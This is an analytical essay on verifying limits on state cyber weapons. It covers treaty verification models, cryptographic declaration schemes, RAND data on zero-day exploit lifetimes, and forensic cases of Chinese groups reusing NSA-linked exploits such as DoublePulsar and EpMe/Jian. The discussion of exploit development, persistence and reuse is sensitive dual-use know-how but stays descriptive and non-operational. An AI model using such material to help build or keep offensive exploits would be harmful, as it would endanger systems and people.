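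Cobalt Strike has something like a missile's unique identifier. Fortra gives each customer's licence a number, which the software embeds in the programs it generates. The number helps investigators group attacks that used the same copy, but people who pirate the product can change or remove it, and so could a state that wanted to hide its copies.

Dual use is a smaller problem for specialised code. Few people outside an electricity company or a research laboratory have a reason to keep code that opens the breakers of one particular substation. Inspectors who found it in a military office would have much more reason for suspicion than if they found tools for breaking into the network, although the officers could say they were studying a captured sample.

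### A ban by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with dual use by defining chemical weapons partly by their purpose, an approach called the general purpose criterion. Under Article II, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, but it is also used to make plastics, so the convention allows factories to have it for that purpose while banning its use in artillery shells.

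A ban based on purpose covers a new chemical weapon as soon as it is invented, whereas a list of banned substances has to be updated first. The Chemical Weapons Convention already applied to the Novichok nerve agents before its members added them to its lists in 2019. A cyber treaty based on purpose would likewise still cover a tool after its developer had changed a few lines and given it a new digital fingerprint.

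Inspectors can check a chemical's type and quantity, though they cannot see its purpose either. Quantity is evidence of purpose, because a laboratory testing gas masks needs far less nerve agent than an army does. The Convention also lists chemicals and sets numerical limits. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous group, which includes sarin, for all permitted purposes.

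Inspectors could learn almost nothing about the purpose of code from its quantity, because a defender studying an exploit needs one copy, and so does an attacker. The type of code would be more useful, for the reason that applies to the substation code, but mainly for specialised payloads. For the tools used in most intrusions, inspectors would have to rely on the owner's account of their purpose.

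A treaty that bans weapons work by its purpose, without a good way to check quantities, can fail to stop a weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention permits work for protective purposes. According to the Stimson Center, a programme to develop a biological warfare agent is practically identical to research on protection against it, and existing instruments cannot verify the intention that separates them. The Soviet Union joined the convention and ran a large secret weapons programme anyway.

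The general purpose criterion also works best when every military use of the weapon is illegal, as it is for members of the chemical treaty, who have given up chemical warfare. But under a numerical cap on cyber weapons, attack would be a permitted purpose, up to the limit. Inspectors would have to separate a state's offensive tools from its defensive ones before they could count anything.

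## Why inspecting a cyber tool can destroy its value

New START inspectors could count the covered shapes on a missile to learn how many warheads it carried, without affecting how well the missile worked. Inspecting an exploit, however, may destroy its value. To illustrate Roguski's explanation of why, suppose a state has declared an exploit for a common remote-access program, and inspectors from a rival state come to check the declaration.

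1. A file name and a description prove nothing, so the inspectors have to examine the code.
2. The code shows how the exploit breaks in, so a competent inspector can work out which vulnerability it uses.
3. The rival state can then protect its own systems and update its detection software. It can also tell the program's maker, who can release a fix to everyone.
4. The exploit no longer works against anyone who has installed the fix.

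The inspected state would lose even if its rival told nobody, because the rival could now use the exploit too. Borghard and Lonergan (2018) point out in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* that inspectors who gained such knowledge might violate the agreement they were enforcing.

Roguski applies the argument to payloads as well. A payload does not need a vulnerability of its own, but security software can recognise it once defenders have a sample. If the payload was written for one substation, the inspectors would also learn which substation to protect.

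The argument is strongest for zero-days. A tool that uses a published vulnerability loses less value when inspected, since a fix is already available and the tool works only against people who have not installed it. Attackers, including those working for states, mostly use such tools. But a treaty would probably target the most capable tools, which are more likely to depend on secrecy.

Officials act as if disclosing vulnerabilities would weaken their capabilities. In 2017 Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, described calls for immediate disclosure as "tantamount to unilateral disarmament". In 2016 the head of US Cyber Command told the Senate that the government reported about 90 per cent of the vulnerabilities it found. Roguski presumes that governments keep the rest for national security purposes.

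Inspectors would also have to find the code. People can write malicious software almost anywhere, so Borghard and Lonergan conclude that a government would have to open all its networks to inspectors, which they consider unthinkable. The alternative is spying. Satellites did much of the checking for missile treaties from a distance, but spying on cyber tools requires breaking into the other side's network. A government that discovered the intrusion could not tell whether its rival was checking compliance or preparing an attack.

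### How much inspection an agreement can bear

Exploits are an extreme case of the trade-off that Vaynman and Volpe describe, between catching cheats and giving away secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a formal model of this conflict. In the basic version, one state could secretly arm and another monitors it. A deal saves both of them the cost of an arms race or a war, and the monitoring state can use part of that saving to reward compliance. The other state complies if cheating would cost it at least as much as it could expect to gain. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the condition is:

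(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

- λ is the chance that a secret arms programme succeeds in a given period.
- τ is the chance that monitoring detects a programme that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward, which the cheat loses if caught.
- G is what the cheat gains from having the new weapon.
- k is the cost of the programme.

Suppose that S is 20, G is 60, k is 2 and λ is 0.2. The right-hand side is then 10, and monitoring has to detect at least 38 per cent of programmes to deter cheating. If the state can arm faster, so that λ is 0.3, the minimum rises to 71 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It is a serious obstacle to controlling cyber weapons, which a state may be able to develop quickly and which resemble civilian software.

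The model also assumes that everyone learns of a successful programme immediately, because the newly armed state wants to use its strength in bargaining. This suits missiles better than exploits, since a state that demonstrates an exploit risks losing it. If success stays secret, only monitoring can expose the cheat, and the requirement in the first example rises from 38 to 50 per cent. But a weapon that its owner cannot show is less useful in bargaining, so G may be smaller.

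Inspections must also meet a security requirement by not revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. A deal with inspections is possible only if some level of openness satisfies both requirements. In this model, if inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting cheating was, because they could make the monitoring as thorough as necessary.

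Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on negotiations with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, talks between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors could not rule out such work without learning how to reach him, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown.

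In Iraq, the dangerous secrets were near the item being limited. An exploit is itself the secret, so inspectors cannot avoid it by choosing their route through a building more carefully. Searching government networks would also raise the problem seen in Iraq, because those networks hold other secrets.

Negotiators have sometimes found ways to inspect weapons without exposing their secrets. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to ban a class of medium-range missiles, but inspections of missile factories would have exposed the design of permitted missiles. American negotiators proposed a sensor for one factory that would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing anything technical about permitted ones. The two governments accepted a treaty with limited inspections in 1987.

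These cases show that governments took the conflict seriously in very different negotiations, but they do not test the theory on cyber weapons. Coe and Vaynman mention cyber weapons only to say that warships should be easier to limit. They also suggest having a neutral body carry out inspections and report only whether a state is complying, but they note that the American Central Intelligence Agency penetrated the international inspection teams in Iraq. A neutral body that inspected exploits would have to protect its computers from every state that wanted the exploits, and one leak could ruin those it had seen.

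### Location, number, thresholds and trade

*Verification in Cyberspace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024) identifies four principles behind existing verification systems. Treaties restrict where items may be, how many a state may have, how high a measurable property may be, or who may trade them.

Restrictions on location work only if inspectors can search a place. Cloud storage can split a file among machines in several places, and even a search of the right machine may miss a hidden file. Reinhold and Reuter give the example of a hidden volume, an encrypted area that looks like free space on a disk. Only someone with the right software and password can find and open it.

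Numerical limits fail because anyone can copy code, and Reinhold and Reuter accept that malware cannot be counted. Counting computers is possible, but the same machine can process a hospital's accounts or carry out an intrusion.

Trade controls depend on tracing goods from seller to buyer. A seller can send code over the internet and disguise its route, so there may be no shipment for a customs officer to stop. Even if officials identified the buyer, they would still need to know how the buyer used the code.

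A threshold needs a property that inspectors can measure and that is related to the danger. Code has measurable properties, such as file size, but a short program can do more damage than a long one. Reinhold and Reuter still consider thresholds the most promising of the four principles, because what matters in cyberspace is often how much someone uses a technology rather than whether they have it. They therefore propose measuring the computers and networks around the code.

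### Measuring computers and traffic instead

Some of their measurements concern the size of a facility:

- its electricity supply and consumption;
- its cooling capacity and the heat it produces;
- its network bandwidth and the amount of data passing through it;
- the number and capacity of its connections to outside networks;
- the number of staff it needs to maintain its systems.

These would be hard for an owner to disguise, and monitors could measure most of them without reading any files. Data centres already record several of them for their own purposes. A sudden increase could reveal that a state was building a large new facility, so the measurements meet the security requirement fairly well.

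They do much less for transparency. A cap on electricity would limit weather forecasting as much as hacking, and it would loosen as computers became more efficient. Reinhold and Reuter note that a 10-kilowatt limit would allow markedly more computing after several years. Writing exploits may also need very little equipment. Ten people with laptops use less power than an electric kettle, and a state could put them in an undeclared office.

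Monitors could also measure what a facility's computers do. They could record network traffic metadata, meaning the sender's and recipient's internet addresses, the time and the amount of data. They could look for connections to anonymisation services such as Tor, which hide where traffic comes from, and for traffic that matches known exploits. To protect the host's privacy, they could shorten the stored addresses so that the records identified a network and not an individual machine.

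This would provide better evidence of hostile activity, but it has two large gaps. First, Reinhold and Reuter acknowledge that monitors cannot directly recognise an exploit for an unknown vulnerability and that attackers can encode exploits to avoid detection. Analysts could recheck stored records once somebody had published the vulnerability, possibly years later. Second, a state could keep attacks off its declared networks and launch them through machines in third countries.

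Traffic records could help verify a promise not to launch attacks from certain networks, but not a limit of 50 exploits, because an unused exploit produces no traffic.

### What a fingerprint can prove

Reinhold and Reuter also want to stop the host from altering the records, and they use digital fingerprints, or hashes, to do this. In a chained log, each new entry's fingerprint also depends on the earlier entries, so changing an old entry would invalidate all the later ones. The chain protects what the monitors recorded but can't recover traffic they missed.

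A state could use fingerprints to declare exploits without showing them, a method cryptographers call a hash commitment. It would calculate the fingerprint of each file, preferably after adding a long random number to prevent guessing, and give the list of fingerprints to the other side. If a dispute arose later, the state could reveal one file and its random number, and the other side would recalculate the fingerprint and check it against the list. A match would prove that the file existed when the state handed over the list and that nobody had changed it since.

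A list of fingerprints does not prove that a state has declared all its exploits. A state with 80 exploits could hand over fingerprints of only 50, and inspectors could not tell from those that the other 30 exist. A fingerprint also does not show what kind of file produced it, since an exploit and a photograph both yield a string of random-looking characters.

Spot checks could help detect false entries. If ten of the 50 files are worthless and inspectors choose five fingerprints at random and see the files behind them, they have about a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one worthless file. But the host may lose any genuine exploit they open, and no number of checks would reveal the 30 missing files.

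### Comparing stockpiles without showing them

In *ExTRUST*, Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023) proposed a more ambitious use of cryptography, a system that would let states discover which vulnerabilities they have in common without revealing the others. They reason that a state has less to lose by disclosing a vulnerability that a rival also knows, because the rival may already have protected itself or may use the same flaw against the state's own systems. Disclosure would also lead to a fix that protected everyone.

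The states first need to describe the same flaw in exactly the same way. The proposed description combines the affected product, a standard category of weakness and the name of the function (the part of the program) that contains the flaw. If the description is too detailed, two states may describe one flaw differently and miss the match. If it is too general, two different flaws may appear to match, and a state might give up an exploit that nobody else had. Reinhold and colleagues prefer to miss some matches because false matches would soon drive states away.

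Reinhold and colleagues' first prototype stored fingerprints of these descriptions in a shared ledger, and every state had a copy. The random numbers that protect an ordinary hash commitment would not work here, because two states would add different numbers and their fingerprints of the same description would never match. Without random numbers, a state can guess descriptions, calculate their fingerprints and look for them in the ledger. They put the number of possible descriptions at about 2⁸¹, but an attacker interested in one product could try far fewer. If that product had 100,000 functions and there were 512 categories of weakness, about 51 million guesses would cover every combination, and an ordinary computer could easily make that many. The attacker could do this on its own copy of the ledger, so nobody would notice.

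The ledger would also reveal how many entries each state had submitted. A state could copy a rival's fingerprint and submit it as its own. The rival would then see a false match and might give up a vulnerability that only it knew.

The final design replaces the ledger with multi-party computation, a method by which several computers calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. The comparison works as follows:

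1. The states agree on a number of entries, high enough for the largest stockpile. Those with fewer vulnerabilities add random dummy entries, which hides how many they have.
2. For each entry, a state also supplies two secret codes, one meaning "shared" and the other "not shared".
3. The computers jointly compare all the entries and select the appropriate code for each.
4. They shuffle the selected codes and publish them. Each state recognises only its own codes, so it learns which of its vulnerabilities at least one other state has.

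When more than two states take part, the result does not reveal which of them has the same vulnerability. A state can no longer test millions of guesses in private, because the comparison requires the others to participate. It could presumably still enter a few guesses in place of dummies and learn from any match, but only as many as the agreed number of entries allows.

Reinhold and colleagues estimated the running time at 31 minutes for five states with up to 500 vulnerabilities each, and at just over eight hours for 15 states with 1,000 each. They based these estimates on a random calculation of similar size rather than a comparison of real stockpiles. Either time would be fast enough for a weekly check. The design does not meet one of the researchers' own requirements, that any state should be able to check for matches without the others' consent. They also leave open whether security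 experts working separately would write matching descriptions of the same flaw. If the descriptions did not match, the system would find few matches.

### Fifty exploits and forty

Suppose one state declares 50 exploits and another declares 40, with only one exploit per vulnerability in each stockpile. ExTRUST deliberately hides the size of each stockpile, so these declarations are an addition to it. The states then run the comparison, find that they share four vulnerabilities, and report those four to the software makers.

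| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Declared before the comparison | 50 | 40 |
| Shared and retired | 4 | 4 |
| Declared afterwards | 46 | 36 |

Each state can check that the other has given up the four, because the makers publish fixes. Old copies of the exploits may still exist, but they no longer work on updated systems. Neither state has had to show the other an exploit that the other did not already know how to build.

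For the remaining 46 and 36 entries, there is no evidence beyond the states' own word. The comparison shows only that they did not match, which could be because an entry describes a genuine secret, because the two states described the same flaw differently, or because someone made it up.

The first state could gain by padding its list. If it had 40 working exploits, it could add ten worthless entries and declare 50. If the treaty then required each side to cut its declared total by a fifth, the state could delete the ten worthless entries and report full compliance without losing a working exploit. It could also leave its best exploits off the list, which would keep them out of the comparison.

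A state has some reason to enter its real vulnerabilities in ExTRUST, because it learns from a match that a rival knows about a flaw in software that its own citizens may use. That incentive makes ExTRUST more plausible as a way for rivals to agree on joint disclosures than as a way to verify a ceiling. The more often two states find the same flaw before somebody fixes it, the more joint disclosures would shrink their stockpiles.

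## How long zero-day exploits last

An exploit can stop working while its owner does nothing. A researcher may find the vulnerability it uses and report it to the software's maker, or the maker may remove the vulnerability by accident while rewriting the program. Missiles leave service too, but their owners decide when, and New START required them to report it. A treaty that counted exploits would have to deal with losses that neither side chose or could predict.

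### Why cyber weapons expire

In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets (2018) calls cyber weapons transitory because they can cause harm only for a limited time, even if the harm is permanent. Other weapons also lose their value eventually, but Smeets argues that cyber weapons differ from them in kind as well as in degree.

The argument rests on a life cycle with six events, which Hall and Rowe (2018) summarise in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*:

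1. A programmer introduces a vulnerability.
2. Somebody discovers it.
3. An attacker exploits it.
4. The software's maker learns of it.
5. The public learns of it.
6. The maker releases a patch.

The order can vary. An attacker may write an exploit only after the patch comes out, for instance, by studying what the patch changed.

Smeets offers six propositions about why some cyber weapons last longer than others. They cover technical features (the type of vulnerability, the access to it and the payload) and the characteristics of attackers and defenders. A payload that shuts down a whole system draws attention at once, while one that quietly copies files may go unnoticed for years. Hall and Rowe explain that hitting many targets has opposing effects on how long a weapon lasts. The attacker is more likely to be discovered early, but some of the victims will probably be slow to install the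 patch.

Smeets also expects short lifetimes to benefit great powers. This is plausible because a large state can more easily keep replacing the exploits it loses. If so, a ceiling of 50 exploits for each side would still favor the larger state.

Hall and Rowe distinguish between "single-use" and "perishable" cyber weapons, terms that people often use interchangeably. A single-use weapon stops working because the victim responds to its use, while a perishable weapon loses its value even if its owner never uses it. In 2014, Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev published a mathematical model with a similar distinction between stealth, the chance that a weapon can be used again after an attack, and persistence, the chance that an unused weapon will still work later. Persistence matters more for a numerical limit because a declared stockpile consists mostly of unused weapons.

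### The RAND study

Few outsiders have been able to measure how long zero-day exploits last, because the owners of secret exploits rarely show them to anyone. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the American research organisation RAND, did so using information on 207 exploits from a private group. The study calls the group BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of the group's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The records covered 2002 to 2016 but left out another 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share.

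For each exploit, Ablon and Bogart tried to establish when the group discovered the vulnerability, when it had a reliable exploit, and when, if ever, an outsider made the vulnerability public. To find the last date, analysts spent 30 to 45 minutes on each vulnerability, searching databases, mailing lists and other public sources. They seldom had permission to run the exploits against current software. By March 2016 the 207 exploits had met various fates:

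| What had happened to the vulnerability | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Still secret, in software that its maker maintained | 66 |
| Still secret, in software that its maker no longer updated | 13 |
| Public, with a security notice or patch | 69 |
| Public, but nobody had labelled it a security flaw | 6 |
| Made public by the group itself | 8 |
| Gone from current versions because developers had rewritten the code | 21 |
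| Uncertain | 24 |

About 40 per cent were therefore dead, meaning that their vulnerabilities were public knowledge. This figure does not give the average lifetime, because many of the others were still alive when the study ended. An exploit from 2013 that was still secret in 2016 had lived for at least three years, but nobody could say how much longer it would last. Leaving out the survivors, or treating them as if they had died when the study ended, would make lifetimes look too short.

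Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They applied it to 127 exploits with a recorded discovery date that were either still secret in maintained software or made public by outsiders. The method includes each exploit for as long as somebody observed it. In yearly steps, the calculation begins as follows:

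- Of the 127 exploits, 26 died in their first year. Observation of another five ended during that year. After an adjustment for those five, the estimated share surviving the year is 79 per cent.
- Ninety-six exploits entered their second year under observation, and ten died. That brings the estimated share surviving two years to 71 per cent.

Ablon and Bogart estimated that a quarter of the exploits would last less than 1.51 years, half would last more than 5.07 years, and a quarter more than 9.53 years.

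The 9.53-year estimate is weak because only three exploits were still under observation after nine years, and the death of one of them lowered the estimated survival rate to below a quarter.

The often-quoted mean of 6.9 years depends on an extra assumption. Some exploits were still alive, so the survival curve never reached zero and Ablon and Bogart had to extend it. They assumed that an exploit's risk of dying stayed constant at about 0.145 per year, which gives a mean life of 1 ÷ 0.145, or 6.9 years. The statistical uncertainty range of 5.4 to 8.8 years applies only to this mean, and many individual exploits died within months.

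These lifetimes also measure how long exploits stay secret more than how long they stay useful. The survival sample left out 21 exploits that stopped working on current software because developers had rewritten the code. Vulnerability researchers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stop working for this reason, so an exploit's working life on up-to-date software is probably shorter than 6.9 years. The sample also left out 13 exploits that may last longer because they target abandoned software, which will never receive a patch.

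Ablon and Bogart then looked for features that might predict how long an exploit lasts. They compared types of vulnerability, operating systems and other platforms, open and closed source code, and classes of exploit, and found no statistically significant differences. Exploits that work from another machine had an estimated mean life of 5.1 years, compared with 7.6 years for those that need existing access to the target, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Negotiators who wanted to give long-lasting exploits more weight in a count would have no reliable way to identify them.

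### One hundred exploits a year later

Ablon and Bogart's other well-known result is that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile in a year. Suppose a state declares 100 newly found exploits. Depending on which result from the study one applies, the number still secret could be quite different:

| Basis for the calculation | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 5.76 per cent a year | 94 | 74 |
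| Constant risk, with a mean life of 6.9 years | 87 | 48 |
| Observed survival of the 127 exploits | 79 | 50 |

The figure of 74 is based on the stockpile losing the same percentage every year. At 5.76 per cent a year, the mean life would be about 17 years, so that rate and the figure of 6.9 years cannot both describe the same set of exploits.

The main reason for the conflict is how Ablon and Bogart calculated the 5.76 per cent. For each of the 14 years, they worked out what percentage of the surviving exploits died that year, then took the median of these percentages. A median gives no extra weight to very bad years. If a stockpile lost 2, 3, 5, 15 and 20 per cent in successive years, the median loss would be 5 per cent and the mean 9.

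Their results for shorter periods show the same effect. The median loss over 90 days was 0.87 per cent, which would add up to only about 3.5 per cent over a year. Over 30 days it was zero, because in most 30-day periods no exploits died. Shorter periods give lower annual rates because the median leaves out more of the deaths, not because the exploits lived longer.

The calculation also covered 192 exploits, compared with 127 in the survival analysis. The larger set included exploits whose status was uncertain and those lost when developers rewrote code. These counted toward the stockpile but not as discoveries by outsiders, which lowered the percentage.

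The rate of loss also depends on the age of the exploits. The survival analysis follows exploits from the day of discovery, and about 21 per cent were lost in their first year, compared with closer to 10 per cent in most later years. A real stockpile contains old and new exploits, so it should lose a smaller share each year than a set of new ones. But 10 per cent is still well above 5.76 per cent, so the mixture of ages cannot explain the whole difference.

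The gap between 87 and 79 comes from assuming constant risk, which spreads exploit deaths evenly over time. Ablon and Bogart acknowledge that this assumption gives too high a survival rate for the first two years.

For 100 newly found exploits, 79 is the best of the three estimates because it comes from observing exploits over their first year. Its statistical uncertainty runs from 71 to 85. For a stockpile of mixed ages, a figure near 90 would be more reasonable. Using 94 for the new exploits would put expected losses at six, compared with about 21 under the best estimate.

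### Why other studies found different rates

In the same year, Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock*, examined 2,649 vulnerabilities in four widely used pieces of software and found duplicates for 268 of them. This gave a rediscovery rate of 10.1 per cent, nearly twice the 5.76 per cent from the RAND study. The rates for the individual programs varied widely:

| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities in sample | Rediscovered |
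|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 2009–2016 | 1,739 | 6.2% |
| Firefox browser | 2012–2016 | 473 | 17.1% |
| Android phone system | 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL encryption library | 2014–2016 | 85 | 2.4% |

Chrome supplied about two-thirds of the sample, so the overall rediscovery rate depends heavily on one program. A sample with more Android vulnerabilities and fewer from Chrome would have had a higher overall rate, even if the rates for Android and Chrome had each stayed the same.

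The studies also started from different sets of vulnerabilities. Herr, Schneier and Morris counted duplicates among reported vulnerabilities. People who report flaws often examine the same popular programs with similar tools, so they are likely to find some of the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart started with vulnerabilities that one private group had kept secret, and checked whether anyone made them public. They suggest that such groups may look for different flaws than people who intend to report them, or use different methods.

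Rediscovery rates for reported vulnerabilities are not always high, however. An earlier study of reward programmes, in which companies pay people for reporting flaws, found that other people had also discovered only 2.25 to 5 per cent of the reported flaws. The software and period studied can affect the rate as much as the collection of vulnerabilities used.

The two headline rates also exaggerate the disagreement with RAND. Herr, Schneier and Morris calculated the share of a whole collection that had duplicates, while the 5.76 per cent is a median yearly loss from a stockpile. The observed first-year loss in the RAND data, about 21 per cent, is higher than 10.1 per cent. None of these numbers should be treated as a general rule for how long exploits last.

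Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras had reported a much shorter time in 2012. According to Hall and Rowe, they found that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before discovery, with a range from 19 days to 30 months. They measured time from the start of an attack, whereas Ablon and Bogart measured it from when the exploit's developers found the vulnerability. If a developer found a vulnerability in 2008, a customer first used the exploit in 2013, and somebody exposed it in 2014, the exploit would have lasted six years by Ablon and Bogart's measure and one year by Bilge and Dumitras's.

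The 312-day average is therefore closer to a measure of how long attacks go unnoticed than of how long exploits keep working. The true average could be longer, because a study of known attacks cannot include those that nobody ever noticed. The RAND data cannot show how much using an exploit shortens its life, because the group did not know when, or whether, its customers used the exploits they bought.

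None of this research measures how often rival states secretly hold the same exploit. Clary (2017) makes this point in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, an article about how the US government decides which vulnerabilities to disclose. The RAND sample was small and may have been unusual, and it compared one private collection with public knowledge. Two intelligence services' collections might overlap more than that, because the services use similar methods, or less, because they have different targets. This unknown rate would determine how many matches two states found in a system such as ExTRUST.

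### Replacing lost exploits

How much these losses would limit a state depends on how quickly it can replace the lost exploits. Ablon and Bogart had development times for 159 exploits, with a median of 22 days from the discovery of the vulnerability to a reliable exploit. Developers finished nearly a third within a week and 71 per cent within 31 days, although the slowest took 955 days. These times can include breaks, because a developer might put a difficult exploit aside and return to it months later.

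The 22 days do not include the search for a vulnerability. People in the business told Ablon and Bogart that this usually takes about a month, though estimates ranged from two weeks to three months. Ablon and Bogart estimated the labour cost of finding a vulnerability and writing the exploit at about $30,000, based on a developer's salary of $150,000 plus overheads.

If finding a vulnerability takes a month and writing the exploit takes 22 days, one researcher could produce about seven exploits a year, and three could replace the 21 that the state in the example would lose. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out searches that find nothing, and because an exploit chain for a well-defended phone is much harder to build than a typical exploit. But even a team ten times as large would be tiny compared with a missile factory's workforce.

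The group could also gain exploits without finding new vulnerabilities. One known flaw was useless in the 32-bit version of a program but became exploitable when the maker released a 64-bit version. Developers sometimes keep lists of flaws they cannot yet use and recheck them after each update. Anyone writing a strict counting rule would have to decide whether to include these flaws. About 14 per cent of the entries in the RAND data had never got beyond a basic demonstration that an exploit might work.

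### What AI models could change

All these studies use data from 2016 or earlier, when people searched for vulnerabilities by reading code or by using automated tools that fed programs large amounts of unusual input. AI models can now do some of the searching, so the lifetimes reported in these studies may no longer apply.

If defenders use AI models to find and fix many more flaws, secret exploits should stop working sooner. Doubling the constant risk from the RAND study would cut the mean life to about three and a half years and leave 75 of 100 exploits still working after one year. A tenfold increase would cut the mean to about eight months and leave 23 working. These figures are not forecasts, but they illustrate how sensitive the result is to the rate of discovery.

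The number of vulnerabilities that AI models find would not show which of these outcomes is more realistic. Suppose defenders fix 500 flaws in a program in a year. The flaw used by a secret exploit would have a 5 per cent chance of being among them if the program contained 10,000 equally discoverable flaws, and a 50 per cent chance if it contained 1,000. Nobody knows the total for most large programs. Ablon and Bogart noted that a low collision rate could mean either that software contains many vulnerabilities or that they are very hard to find.

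Some flaws are easier to find than others. An AI model might find thousands that skilled attackers never thought worth keeping, but miss the flaws they chose to keep. Or it might find exactly the flaws they kept, especially if the attackers used similar models to search the same code.

A software company's patch count has the same limitation, because it measures the volume of repairs. The time from disclosure to exploitation instead measures how quickly attackers react once a vulnerability is no longer secret. Long before attackers used AI models, that time could be short. Hall and Rowe describe a Windows flaw that Microsoft patched on 11 November 2014. Somebody published an exploit the next day, and there was evidence of its use by 14 November.

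To measure lifetimes, researchers would need a collection like RAND's that records when its owner discovered each vulnerability, and would have to check which ones somebody later found with an AI model. They would also need to measure how quickly states replace the exploits they lose. If the models also helped attackers find vulnerabilities and write exploits faster, a state could lose more exploits each year and still have more in total.

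### What expiry does to a numerical limit

Expiry would gradually disarm a state that stopped acquiring exploits. The survival estimates suggest that about half of a new stockpile would be public after five years. But a state allowed 100 exploits would normally keep finding and building replacements to stay near that ceiling, and the same researchers could build more than the treaty allowed. A ban on new exploits would reduce stockpiles much faster than a ceiling, but inspectors would have to verify that a few people with laptops were not writing any.

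Losses would also make declarations harder to interpret than they were under New START, whose inspectors never had to estimate how many missiles had been lost by chance. If the state declared 100 exploits one year and 80 the next, it might have lost 20, or lost ten and hidden ten. The published data are consistent with both.

Expiry would help inspectors in some ways. As vulnerabilities became public, a state could reveal more of the files behind its declared fingerprints while giving up little. Inspectors might also become suspicious if almost none of the declared vulnerabilities ever became public, since nobody rediscovers worthless entries. But this test would detect only extreme padding. If a list of 100 contained only 50 genuine exploits, others might discover about ten of the vulnerabilities in the first year, which is also a believable number for 100 genuine exploits of mixed ages.

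Even the owner of a stockpile may not know exactly how many zero-day exploits it holds, so a state's honest declaration could already be wrong when it is made. Ablon and Bogart's analysts could not determine the status of 24 of the 207 exploits, even with access to exploit code and documentation. Some vulnerabilities had also become public in one product while remaining secret in another that used the same code.

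A treaty would then need a rule for when to remove an exploit from the count. The most obvious choice is when a patch is released, but an exploit can still work after that because many people do not install patches promptly. The Heartbleed vulnerability in OpenSSL put about 600,000 websites at risk when it became public in April 2014. Hall and Rowe report that only half had installed the fix two months later, and that a search in January 2017 still found 199,594 vulnerable devices. Leaked government tools have also remained useful after the vulnerabilities they exploit were patched.

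Publication would be an even worse cut-off, because a published vulnerability may have no patch. The Windows exploit Hot Potato used several vulnerabilities, some reported as early as 2000. Microsoft still had not fixed them in 2016, saying that a fix would prevent different versions of Windows from working together. RAND's method would have counted such vulnerabilities as dead because they were public, although attackers could still use them against fully updated computers.

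If a limit stopped counting exploits once a patch came out, a state could keep any number of old ones for use against hospitals, small companies or other organisations that update slowly. Counting old exploits would mean including thousands that anyone can download, and the ceiling would be a poor measure of the state's ability to break into a well-protected network. A rule that counted only exploits that still work would have to specify the target, because the same exploit might fail against a defence ministry that updates its computers every week but work against a water company that has not updated its computers for three years.

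## Cyber tools reused by others after exposure

A state can also lose control of an exploit that still works. When someone copies it, the state keeps its copy and may not notice. Inspectors enforcing a treaty that counted exploits would then have one more to find, held by someone who never built it.

Tools reach new users in three main ways. A victim, or anyone monitoring the victim's network, can capture a tool while its owner is using it. A thief or an insider can take the files from the owner's computers and pass them on or publish them. A customer or middleman can resell a tool. The evidence comes from forensic reports, in which security companies compare code from attacks with other code. These comparisons can show fairly reliably that one group copied from another, but they seldom show how the second group got the code.

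### Capture: NSA-linked exploits in Chinese hands

Security researchers use the name "Equation Group" for hackers they believe are part of the US National Security Agency (NSA). In 2016 and 2017, somebody published many of the group's tools. Investigators later found that two Chinese groups had used versions of some of these tools before they were published.

Symantec's *Buckeye* describes one of these groups, which spied mainly on organisations in the United States. On 31 March 2016 Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, an educational institution in Belgium. It installed a version of DoublePulsar, an Equation Group backdoor (a program that lets an intruder back into a computer), more than a year before the original became public in April 2017.

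Buckeye installed DoublePulsar using two Windows vulnerabilities, both zero-days at the time. Two of the Equation Group's own exploits used one of these vulnerabilities. Buckeye added the other, which Microsoft did not patch until March 2019.

Symantec does not know how Buckeye obtained the tools. It suggests that the group may have recorded the network traffic of an Equation Group attack and built its own version from that. It finds less technical support for two other explanations, a poorly secured Equation Group server and a rogue insider. Buckeye never used the program the Equation Group used to manage these tools, so it had probably obtained only a few of them, which fits recorded traffic better than the theft of a whole collection.

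The evidence of copying is stronger for Jian, an exploit that gives an intruder who is already on a Windows computer full control of it. The American defence company Lockheed Martin caught the exploit and reported it to Microsoft, which patched the vulnerability in March 2017 and attributed the exploit to a Chinese group, APT31. In *The Story of Jian*, Itkin and Cohen (2021), two researchers at the security company Check Point, describe how they searched for other files containing an unusual table from Jian and found leaked Equation Group tools from 2013. One of these, EpMe, exploited the same vulnerability.

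This could have been a collision, so Itkin and Cohen compared details that the vulnerability did not dictate:

- Both exploits place a set of fake graphics objects in the same positions in memory, although other positions would have worked.
- Both use the same arbitrary values, including a window named "h", a print job numbered 5 and a two-character string that makes no sense in Chinese, Japanese or Korean.
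- Jian contains code for Windows 2000, which never had the vulnerability. In the Equation Group's version, this code belongs to a module that EpMe shared with another exploit, and that exploit did work on Windows 2000.
- APT31's developers renumbered some of the codes for Windows versions but not others, which introduced an error into a part of the program that Jian never ran.

The last two details also indicate who copied from whom. According to the dates in Jian's files, APT31 had its copy by October 2014, about two and a half years before the original became public. Developers can falsify such dates, but these fit the rest of the evidence.

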